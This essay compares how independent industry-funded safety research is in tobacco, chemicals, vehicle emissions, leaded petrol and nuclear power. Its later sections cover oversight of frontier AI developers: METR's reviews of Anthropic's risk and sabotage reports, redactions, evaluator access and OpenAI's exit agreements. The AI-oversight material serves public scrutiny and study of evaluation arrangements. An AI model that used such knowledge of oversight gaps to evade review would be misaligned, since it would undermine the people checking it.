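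Whoever holds the data decides who may check a published result. The power to dismiss the director can influence which projects the director chooses even if nobody uses it, because the director can guess which ones would annoy the people who pay their salary.

A research body's charter can give these powers to different people, so the body may pass some tests and fail others. Counting the passes would be a mistake, because one serious failure can outweigh four passes. A study finds harm only if somebody asks about it, a competent person looks for it, and that person gets the data.

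### The Frank Statement and its committee

On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to studies linking smoking with lung cancer. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran the resulting committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building. On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that appeared in 448 newspapers and reached about 43 million people.

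A document in the tobacco archives headed *Jan. 4, 1954* reproduces the text. The sponsors, 14 companies and trade associations, promised to:

- help pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", on top of what individual companies already spent
- set up a joint industry group, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, for this purpose
- put "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge of the research
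- invite scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry" to serve on an advisory board.

They also called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and said they would always cooperate closely with public health officials.

A careful reader could have found weak points that morning. The board would only advise, and the sponsors did not say who would appoint its members or who could dismiss the scientist in charge.

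The sponsors kept their promise to appoint reputable scientists. Their first scientific director was the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, who held the post until 1971. A federal official who spent two days with him in 1962 called him one of the most estimable men he had ever met. The first advisory board included Edwin Wilson, a leading Harvard statistician, and the lung surgeon William Rienhoff. But scientists from the tobacco companies had helped choose the board, and it included nobody known to favour the view that cigarettes cause disease.

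In 1959 Little listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Testifying in a lawsuit the following year, he said the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. By that reasoning, the committee would study smoke only after somebody else had settled the question. The committee ruled out most of the ordinary ways to find out whether smoking causes cancer. Little had also refused to fund animal experiments, which he thought relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology, the study of disease patterns in human populations.

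Some of the later grants from the committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for excellent science. Henry Lynch's studies of cancer within families, for example, led to the discovery of two breast cancer genes. But in a 1989 survey, only one in six of the council's grantees said their research had anything to do with the relationship between smoking and health.

Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991), in *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe*, found that the vast majority of grantees thought smoking caused a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93 per cent of those surveyed strongly believed that smoking causes most lung cancer deaths. The industry replied that it sponsored studies without regard to their results. That may be true, but researchers working on other subjects can't produce an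 unwelcome result about cigarettes. The funding programme could still be useful to the industry. Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, notes that knowledgeable observers thought the companies intended its existence to reinforce public doubt.

### The case for the council

Harmon McAllister, the council's last scientific director, defended the council in the *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, written testimony that the tobacco companies submitted to a federal court. He testified that the companies never told the council how to run its main grant programme, although some of their scientists and executives proposed redirecting it towards more "helpful" science in the 1970s. Sixteen of the 43 scientists who served on the advisory board received grants while they were members. McAllister pointed out that they left the room when the board discussed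 their own applications, and that members of government grant panels commonly hold government grants too.

But McAllister conceded that the companies controlled the council. They elected its directors, approved its budget each year and, in his words, "in effect owned CTR". They could have closed it at any time. For several years after 1978, the council's lawyers reviewed some grant applications, and McAllister understood that these lawyers also represented one or more of the companies.

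Some of the money bypassed the advisory board. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* quotes a federal court's findings on a separate set of studies that the companies' senior lawyers commissioned and directed for possible use in litigation. These studies cost $18.3 million between 1966 and 1990, which is small compared with the $300 million or more that the industry said it spent on the committee's research over about 40 years. An outsider who examined only the main grant programme would have missed these studies.

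Much of the evidence against the companies came out through litigation. One central collection consists of 116 documents that lawyers for the state of Connecticut assembled for a 1998 lawsuit over the cost of treating smokers. These documents, and others from the companies' document websites, show that the companies broke the promises they made in the Frank Statement. They maintained until 1999 that nobody had proved smoking harmful, although some of their own scientists had accepted the danger in the 1950s, and they left many findings unpublished. A search of a federal database of more than 63,000 papers on smoking and health for the names of 29 industry executives, senior scientists and committee leaders found fewer than 100 papers by them. This low number is weaker evidence that the companies withheld research than it seems, because executives rarely publish research.

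Connecticut's lawyers chose their documents to prove misrepresentation, so the collection is not a fair sample of opinion inside the industry. McAllister has the opposite bias, because he had worked for the council for 21 years and was still its paid consultant. Both sides accept that company scientists helped pick the first board and that the companies could shut the council down at will, so these are the safest facts to rely on.

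### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 the US Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions. The makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each produced research to defend its own position. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes how the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a better arrangement. In 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the industry fund in roughly equal shares.

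Both sides must agree on the institute's board. The board then appoints two committees without asking the sponsors. One picks studies by competition, and the other reviews the results. The institute publishes all results, with the reviewers' commentary, and takes no position on policy.

| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the researchers? | The scientific director, advised by a board that company scientists first helped to pick | A committee that the sponsors do not appoint |
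| Who chooses the questions? | The director and the advisory board | Sponsors comment on a five-year plan, and the committee selects the studies |
| Who controls renewal? | The cigarette companies, every year | The EPA and the vehicle industry, every five years |
| Who holds the data? | Grantees held their own, and the companies kept their internal research | Researchers, but the institute has full access and tries to open the data to others |
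| Who can dismiss the director? | Directors elected by the companies | A board that both sides have accepted |

The institute's best-known test was a reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities study. In 1993 the Harvard researchers reported that, among about 8,000 adults, the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The EPA used the finding to support tighter limits on fine particles. Industry groups wanted the raw data, which Harvard withheld to protect the participants' privacy. The EPA, the industry and Congress called for a reanalysis, so the institute chose an independent team and gave it access to all the data. In 2000 the team reported that it had checked the records and reproduced the original result, and that the link between fine particles and deaths remained when it used other statistical models. This strengthened the case for regulating vehicle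 makers, which had helped to fund the institute.

Joint funding does not by itself make researchers independent. The tobacco committee had joint funding, but its sponsors all wanted the same answer. Government sponsorship is not enough either. Around 1970 the US National Cancer Institute was trying to develop a safer cigarette. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the institute invited tobacco companies onto the committee planning this work, because they knew the product and would have to put the results into practice. The companies therefore had a part in choosing the research questions.

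The EPA's money probably mattered less than its veto over the board, which kept the industry from filling it with sympathetic people. The law also mattered, because vehicle makers had to produce evidence about their emissions, and evidence that the EPA distrusted would have been of little use to them. Cigarette companies had no such duty in 1954 and could go on selling for as long as the question of harm stayed open. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of the veto and the law, but both look more important than how the funding was split.

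The institute is most vulnerable when its funding comes up for renewal. The EPA provided $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018). Either funder could cripple the institute by declining to pay for the next plan, though neither could make it more sympathetic without the other's agreement.

Greenbaum was the institute's president, so his account needs outside support. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that officials from both the EPA and the industry considered the institute's work credible and objective, though the institute had completed only four of its 49 projects by then. The EPA rated at least 44 per cent of the research as highly relevant to current policy, which suggests that an independent body can spend a good deal of money on research its sponsors don't urgently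 need. Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) described a study finding that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced adverse birth outcomes, a result that a body controlled by vehicle makers would have had little reason to publicise.

### Safety research at AI developers

Frontier AI developers do much of the research on the dangers of their own models, and the company usually holds all five powers over that work. OpenAI's Superalignment team had respected leaders and an important question, but OpenAI controlled the chips and reportedly gave the team far fewer than it had promised. Control over resources lets a company limit research without altering its findings.

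Internal researchers can still report bad results. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly. But outsiders can't know how many tests OpenAI skipped, or ran without disclosing the results.

Outside evaluators tend to fall short in different ways. The Future of Life Institute chose the expert reviewers for its 2026 *AI Safety Index*, so developers could not influence the grades by appointing friendly reviewers. But the reviewers had no general right to inspect a company's models or internal records. They could judge only what the developers published or volunteered and what journalists had uncovered.

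Evaluators who test a model before its release see more, but only because the developer gives them access. An evaluator that refuses all payment may still need the developer's goodwill to test the next model. If developers are a little slower to invite back evaluators who criticise them, the result over several models will resemble the shrinking group of 20 scientists. This risk comes from the arrangement and does not show that any particular evaluator has softened a report. A useful check is whether an evaluator already has a right to test the next model, whatever it writes about this one.

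A shared research fund would not remove the problem if only the developers paid into it and appointed its board, as the tobacco companies did with theirs. Copying the Health Effects Institute would mean giving a government, or another party with different interests, a veto over the board. The board would pick the evaluators, and the developers would have to guarantee them access for several years at a time.

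### The argument that only insiders can do the work

Developers can object that outsiders lack the skill and access to study the most advanced models. They are partly right about skill. In the 1950s a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds was studying potential carcinogens in the smoke of Camel cigarettes, and probably few people outside the industry knew the product as well. Still, the Council for Tobacco Research never had a laboratory and paid scientists at universities, hospitals and other institutions to do the research, so the cigarette companies evidently thought outsiders were competent enough.

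Insiders can also contribute expertise without controlling the research. In the 1980s the Health Effects Institute commissioned a set of papers on what scientists still needed to learn about vehicle emissions. *Project History and Organization* (Watson 1988) records that the authors presented their outlines to the institute's sponsors and others at a 1985 meeting and invited comments. Three of the 47 outside peer reviewers worked for General Motors or Ford. The authors could use the reviewers' suggestions but were free to present their own interpretation of the problems.

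Lack of access is a weaker objection, because the developer decides who gets access. It may have good reasons to restrict access, such as the danger that somebody will steal a model or misuse a version with its safeguards removed. Harvard also had a good reason to protect its participants' medical records, but the reanalysis team still got the data it needed, on terms that preserved confidentiality.

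Some experiments will probably stay inside the companies for a while. Outsiders can still learn from them if they give more weight to reports of danger than to reports of safety. Suppose a company's laboratory reports danger for 30 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, and reports the rest as safe. If a model has an even chance of being dangerous, a report of danger raises that probability to 75 per cent, while a report of safety lowers it only to 44 per cent. A regulator could then reasonably act on the laboratory's warnings at once, but should ask somebody else to check its reports of safety.

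## Freedom to publish adverse results

If a firm can block publication of the research it funds, an independent laboratory may find that a product is dangerous without the public ever learning of it. A pledge passes the publication test if people who find harm may publish within a fixed time, without the firm's consent and without penalty. If the contract sets no time limit, the firm can delay publication for years by asking for revisions. If researchers could lose their jobs or their next grant for publishing, many will keep quiet even when the contract allows them to publish.

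### Comment, delay, redaction and veto

Research contracts seldom forbid publication outright. More often they reserve one or more of four rights for the firm.

| Right | What the firm may do | When the right can hide harm |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Read the draft and send objections, which the researchers may ignore | When the firm also controls the researchers' next grant |
| Delay | Hold the paper back for a set period | When the period has no end, or restarts with every revision |
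| Redact | Remove particular passages | When the finding depends on those passages |
| Veto | Stop publication | Always |

A sincere firm has good reasons to want to review a paper before publication and to delay its release. Its chemists may notice that somebody mislabelled a sample, and universities commonly give sponsors a month or more to file for patents before a paper appears. Redaction is harder to judge, because outsiders can't see what the firm removed. A veto lets the firm see the result before deciding whether to allow publication. Even an unused veto makes the published record harder to trust, because readers can't tell whether the firm has blocked other studies.

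### Selective publication

Suppose a solvent raises the rate of liver disease from 20 cases per 1,000 workers to 30. Its maker pays for ten careful studies of 1,000 exposed workers each. The case counts vary by chance: 21, 23, 25, 27, 29, 31, 33, 35, 37 and 39. The maker can veto publication and releases only the four lowest results.

| | Cases found | Cases expected without the solvent | Apparent increase |
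|---|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 300 | 200 | 50% |
| The four published studies | 96 | 80 | 20% |

The published increase is less than half the real one, and each paper looks inconclusive. Even the highest of the four counts, 27 cases, would be equalled or exceeded by chance about 8 per cent of the time. By contrast, if 200 cases were expected, 300 or more would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. A reviewer could check the four papers line by line and find no mistakes.

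A firm can easily guard against the suspicion that it is hiding adverse results by listing every study in a public register before the study begins. Readers would then know to ask about any that went unpublished.

### What the cigarette companies kept back

The Frank Statement of 1954 promised close cooperation with public health officials, which is hard to reconcile with keeping relevant research from them, but it did not explicitly promise to publish every result. Scientists with ordinary grants from the industry's research council could generally publish. The companies had much more control over work done in their own laboratories or under contract.

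In the early 1960s British American Tobacco paid the Battelle laboratory in Geneva to study how nicotine acts on the body. *The Cigarette Papers* (1996), by Stanton Glantz, John Slade and colleagues, describes what happened to the results, using internal documents from the company's American subsidiary, Brown & Williamson. In July 1963 the subsidiary's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote in a confidential memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A committee advising the US Surgeon General was then reviewing the evidence on smoking. Executives discussed giving it the Battelle research and decided not to. The committee's report, in January 1964, classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, and the Surgeon General did not formally call nicotine addictive until 1988. The committee might have reached the same view if it had seen the Battelle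 research, but the companies kept it from considering that evidence.

Twenty years later Philip Morris used an outright veto. Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at the company, and his colleague Paul Mele had found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted their paper in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it and closed their laboratory the following year. Confidentiality agreements kept both men from speaking freely until 1994, when Philip Morris released them from the agreements and they testified to Congress. Other researchers had already shown something similar in monkeys, so the company could not keep the whole idea secret. But *Psychopharmacology* did not publish a strong demonstration in rats until 1989, when it printed one by a Canadian team.

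The industry's research council could also use its funding to pressure researchers. Freddy Homburger, who ran a laboratory in Massachusetts, exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke in the early 1970s and found cancers of the larynx. He said the council had changed his grant into a contract so that it could control publication. By his account, its representatives then pressed him not to call the growths cancer and warned that he would get no more money if he refused. Homburger had a grievance, but his account shows how a sponsor can turn comments on a draft into something close to a veto.

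### Vinyl chloride, 1972–1974

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In 1970 Pierluigi Viola, a physician at the chemical company Solvay, reported that rats developed tumours after breathing the gas at 30,000 parts per million. That was 60 times the American workplace limit of 500, so producers could doubt that the result meant much for their workers. European companies then paid Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, to test lower doses. By autumn 1972 Maltoni had found angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood vessels, in the livers of rats that breathed 250 parts per million, half the American limit.

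In *Deceit and Denial* (2002), the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner reconstructed what the companies did next, mainly from documents that surfaced in a Louisiana lawsuit. The European companies offered to share Maltoni's results with American producers, through the Manufacturing Chemists' Association, if the Americans promised not to disclose them without European consent. The Americans agreed in October 1972 and learned the details over the next few months.

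In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace hazards, publicly asked for information on vinyl chloride. Industry representatives met its officials that July but, according to Markowitz and Rosner, did not tell them about the liver cancers at 250 parts per million. A Union Carbide participant reported afterwards that the meeting had reduced the chance of hasty action by NIOSH. The historians also quote an industry memo whose writer worried that silence might look like evidence of "an illegal conspiracy by industry".

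The secrecy ended because workers had died. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich told NIOSH that several men from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. Maltoni's results came out at a federal hearing the next month. The government cut the exposure limit to 50 parts per million in April and adopted a final limit of 1 part per million that October.

A committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science concluded in 1975 that the suppression had left tens of thousands of workers exposed without warning for perhaps two years. The dates suggest about 15 months. Nobody can say how many deaths the suppression added, because angiosarcoma usually appears decades after exposure.

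About 20 chemical companies later challenged this history. Markowitz had agreed to testify for a former worker with liver cancer, and the companies hired Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, to assess the book. Scranton accused Markowitz and Rosner of overgeneralising, misusing their sources and breaching their profession's ethical standards. The companies also subpoenaed scholars who had reviewed the manuscript for its publisher. The two historians published a rebuttal, and the historian Jon Wiener defended them in *The Nation* in 2005, calling the companies' actions a campaign to discredit them.

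Scranton worked for the defendants and Markowitz for the plaintiff, so both had a stake. They disagree mostly about motive, and about how far a handful of memos can show what a whole industry intended. A reader can rely on the sequence of events without settling that dispute. The American producers accepted the secrecy terms, they heard about the liver cancers, and the public learned of the cancers only after Goodrich reported the deaths. The producers could say that the results were preliminary and belonged to the Europeans, but they had chosen to sign the agreement, which let them truthfully tell a regulator that they were not free to share the data. A sincere firm in their position would have insisted on an exception for health authorities before signing.

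### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees often learn about a hazard before anyone else, and a firm can make it expensive for them to talk after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the terms existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and said the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

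Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents bearing Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the obligation was mutual. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged using similar terms in some severance agreements and said it would not enforce them.

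No one has shown that OpenAI ever carried out the threat. The terms could still do harm, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. The secrecy clause made this worse, since outsiders could take former staff's silence as a sign that they had nothing to report.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice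 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor got access to try those models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

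Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the withheld details were confidential and could have helped its competitors speed up their work. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

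Readers can still check part of the case. In METR's main analysis, a composite of many benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of the team settled on about two largely because of evidence that nobody else can see.

It is also unclear whether a finding of rapid progress is adverse. It worries people who fear that AI will advance faster than its safeguards, but it may please investors in a company preparing to sell shares. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is a clearer test, because a company gains little from hearing that it has misjudged or understated a danger.

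In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

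The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not an outright falsehood, but it left out the doubt that mattered most to anyone watching the threshold and so understated how fast research might be accelerating. METR was free to publish that criticism, and the cigarette companies never gave an outside critic comparable freedom. In May, METR (2026) had also written that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

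### When a firm says a finding is too sensitive

Some results are dangerous to publish. A laboratory that learns how to make a virus spread more easily shouldn't publish the method, and an AI developer that finds a way around its own safeguards needs time to fix the flaw. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two kinds of reason for withholding safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial secrecy protects the firm, so outsiders should want stronger grounds before accepting it as a reason not to publish.

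In the METR case the two reasons overlap. A training method that speeds up Anthropic would also help its competitors, and anyone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has reason to keep it from them. That makes the defence stronger than it was for vinyl chloride, because knowing that the gas causes cancer in rats at 250 parts per million would not have helped a competitor make plastic.

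But the defence is much stronger for withholding methods than for withholding conclusions. A competitor learns little from hearing that the true speed-up might exceed two. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the 1.97 figure in November, so unless the figure had stopped being sensitive in those three months, the company could have published something close to it in August. A firm can often give a range, or state a result without the method. It can also set an expiry date for a redaction, which should be easy because methods in this field go out of date so quickly.

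Another check is whether the firm will show the material in confidence to someone who is not a competitor. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks. But if it also refuses to share the report in confidence, the fear of helping competitors will be a weaker explanation for withholding it, and the company should give the committee another reason.

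### An outside reader of the full text

METR's arrangement is a partial answer. An outside reviewer reads everything, the firm removes what it must, and the reviewer says publicly whether the removed material changes the conclusion. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers judged redactions by their scope, the company's reasons for them, the balance between its interests and the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement with the report. They examined five redactions and thought that none hid much the public needed, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

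In the November assessment, by contrast, METR warned about the redactions. This makes its earlier reassurances more believable, because a reviewer's assurance is worth more when the reviewer is known to withhold it sometimes. Anthropic's acceptance of terms that let METR say publicly how much was missing also counts somewhat in its favour, since a firm bent on concealment would have tried to hide the redactions themselves.

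Readers still have to take the reviewer's judgement on trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team did not fully agree. Another expert might have read the same data differently, but can't reassess it when told only that the redactions mattered. It would help if reviewers also said which conclusion the redacted evidence supports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the public one, but had to infer this.

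A check on redactions also misses whatever the firm never wrote into the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no redactions to comment on in the February report, but that report relied substantially on internal evidence that the public could not see. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. In the November project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion, so there was no conclusion to redact.

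Some agreements also give the firm a say over the wording. When METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result. METR could have refused to sign, and it disclosed the arrangement, but readers of the final text can't tell what changed. An evaluator may also drop criticism after the firm explains itself privately. In the sabotage review, METR dropped one objection and softened another after Anthropic sent it information that the public has not seen. The objections may well have been mistaken, but outsiders can't check the information that led METR to change them.

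METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined. Mowshowitz backs Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators know far less than METR about training AI models and would need expert help to understand the full report, but they could ask for the next one without relying on the company's goodwill.

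## Whether the hazard is reduced while the research runs

Even when independent researchers are free to publish whatever they find, their work takes months or years, and people remain exposed in the meantime. Honest uncertainty about a hazard is a good reason to run a study, but it does not by itself justify full exposure until the study ends, because the product may be harming people now.

A pledge passes this test if it provides interim protection, such as a lower exposure limit or a halt in sales, sets a date on which somebody must decide with whatever evidence exists, and states what happens if the study is late or inconclusive. Keeping the protection in place by default gives the firm a reason to finish the study, whereas letting sales continue allows it to earn money from every month of delay.

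### What waiting costs

If nobody reduces the exposure, the expected harm during a study is

p × N × r × T

where p is the probability that the hazard is real, N is the number of people exposed, r is the number of extra cases per person per year if it is real, and T is the length of the study in years. Take Calder's 3,000 workers, and suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the solvent damages one extra liver per 100 workers each year.

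| Length of study | Expected cases if 3,000 workers are exposed throughout | Expected cases if the number exposed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 9 |
| 3 years | 27 | 63 |
| 6 years | 54 | 567 |

If harm is proportional to exposure, a limit that cuts exposure by three-quarters would prevent about 40 of the 54 cases in the six-year study. The last column shows why a new product that is spreading quickly needs early protection.

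Waiting can still be reasonable. Suppose the limit costs $1 million a year. If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, the limit prevents an expected 6.75 cases a year, at about $148,000 each. If the chance is 1 per cent, each case prevented costs about $4.4 million, and a ministry might prefer to wait for a short study. Waiting is also easier to defend when the harm is reversible, or when the protective measure is itself dangerous, such as withdrawing a drug that patients need.

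### The Ethyl suspension of 1925

In the early 1920s engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors set up with its industrial partners, soon took over the business. In October 1924 five workers died and 35 others fell seriously ill after handling the concentrated compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. Ethyl stopped sales on 5 May 1925, before a conference that the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had called for 20 May.

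Ethyl's representative told the conference that the board had acted "without any pressure whatsoever". But the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) attributes the suspension to a suggestion from the Surgeon General, who had no legal power to order one. Either way, the suspension provided interim protection because, like OpenAI's training pause in 2026, it interrupted the hazardous activity itself.

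Suspending sales probably cost Ethyl little compared with what was at stake. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* recounts that in 1923 Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind the additive, expected it to bring in about $36 million a year. American use of the additive grew from 700,000 pounds in 1924 to 510 million pounds by 1956. An insincere company would also have given up a year of small sales to protect a market that size, so the suspension is only modest evidence of good faith.

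The delegates argued about how long the halt should last. Two New York health experts proposed that sales stay stopped until a committee of scientists had reported. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, was inclined to agree that resuming sales would be a mistake, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. The delegates settled for praising Ethyl's decision to stop "temporarily". They asked for a report by 1 January if possible, paid for entirely with public money, but did not agree on what should happen if the evidence was still thin by then.

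This reflected a disagreement about the burden of proof. A hospital director who had treated the poisoned workers wanted the fuel kept off the market until somebody had conclusively shown it was safe. Howard thought only proof of harm should stop its sale. David Edsall of Harvard told the conference that measuring the danger would require large, careful studies over a long time. On his view, a report due in seven months could not satisfy either side.

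Francis Patterson, a Pennsylvania health official, raised a more practical objection when he asked where the clinical data would come from if nobody sold the fuel. Interim protection can remove the exposure that researchers want to study. The committee got around this problem by going to Ohio, where people had used leaded petrol the longest and some customers still had stocks of the additive.

*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reported on 252 men. Doctors and laboratory staff checked the men for symptoms, for speckled blood cells, which lead can cause, and for lead in their stools, without knowing which men had worked with leaded petrol.

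| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of stool ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and fuel workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and fuel workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 83% |

The garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who did not, but none had recognisable lead poisoning. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel.

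The blind examinations were good practice, but the study was too small and too early to show that the fuel was safe. Even if one garage worker in 50 would have developed poisoning, a sample of 57 had about a 32 per cent chance of including no cases. Those exposed to leaded petrol had typically used it for about two years. All the subjects were adult men, and the researchers could not observe what would happen to children in cities where nearly every car burned leaded petrol.

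Howell and his colleagues warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and that conditions could change greatly if the fuel became widespread. They urged Congress to pay for further work under the Surgeon General, and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

State health officers approved proposed regulations on 25 May 1926, and Ethyl resumed sales shortly afterwards, about a year after it had stopped. No state adopted the regulations, apparently because Ethyl's promise to follow them removed the pressure to do so. The historians Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) found that Ethyl and scientists it employed carried out the later studies. Robert Kehoe, who led this work, argued that the industry should pay for the research instead of the public.

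In 1959 a new Surgeon General's committee called it "regrettable" that nobody had done the follow-up work. The committee could not say how much lead Americans had accumulated since 1926, because measurements had not continued. It still accepted the industry's request to raise the maximum lead content of petrol by a third. The Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, by people who worked on that rule, explains that the agency interpreted the law as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable proof of harm. Type Investigations (2000) cites the agency's later estimate that lead-related heart disease killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.

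### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

In 2008 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a utility that had earlier falsified inspection records, received an estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. After 2002 the plant's tsunami defences were 5.4 to 5.7 metres high, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The estimate relied on a 2002 government assessment that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where historical records showed none.

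Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive at TEPCO, heard the company's tsunami estimate in June 2008. He approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its method for calculating tsunamis. TEPCO took no specific measures in response to the estimate, and its board did not discuss it, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). The referral raises the same question as a safety pledge about what a firm should do while experts work, although TEPCO did not announce it and so made no pledge in the strict sense.

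TEPCO had a respectable reason to consult the engineers. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman described the estimate as a trial calculation that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the wave would start. The company also searched the coast for sediment from a great tsunami of 869. TEPCO (2011) reported finding none in southern Fukushima Prefecture, which gave its doubts some support.

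An internal TEPCO document from 2008 described better tsunami defences as "inevitable" because the company had to expect bigger waves than it had planned for. *Fukushima power plant operator 'knew of need to protect against tsunami'* reports that lawyers suing TEPCO used the document to argue that it already knew it needed to act. TEPCO could honestly have doubted the exact height while expecting the final figure to exceed its defences. In that case, it needed the study to decide how high to build a wall, but not whether to act.

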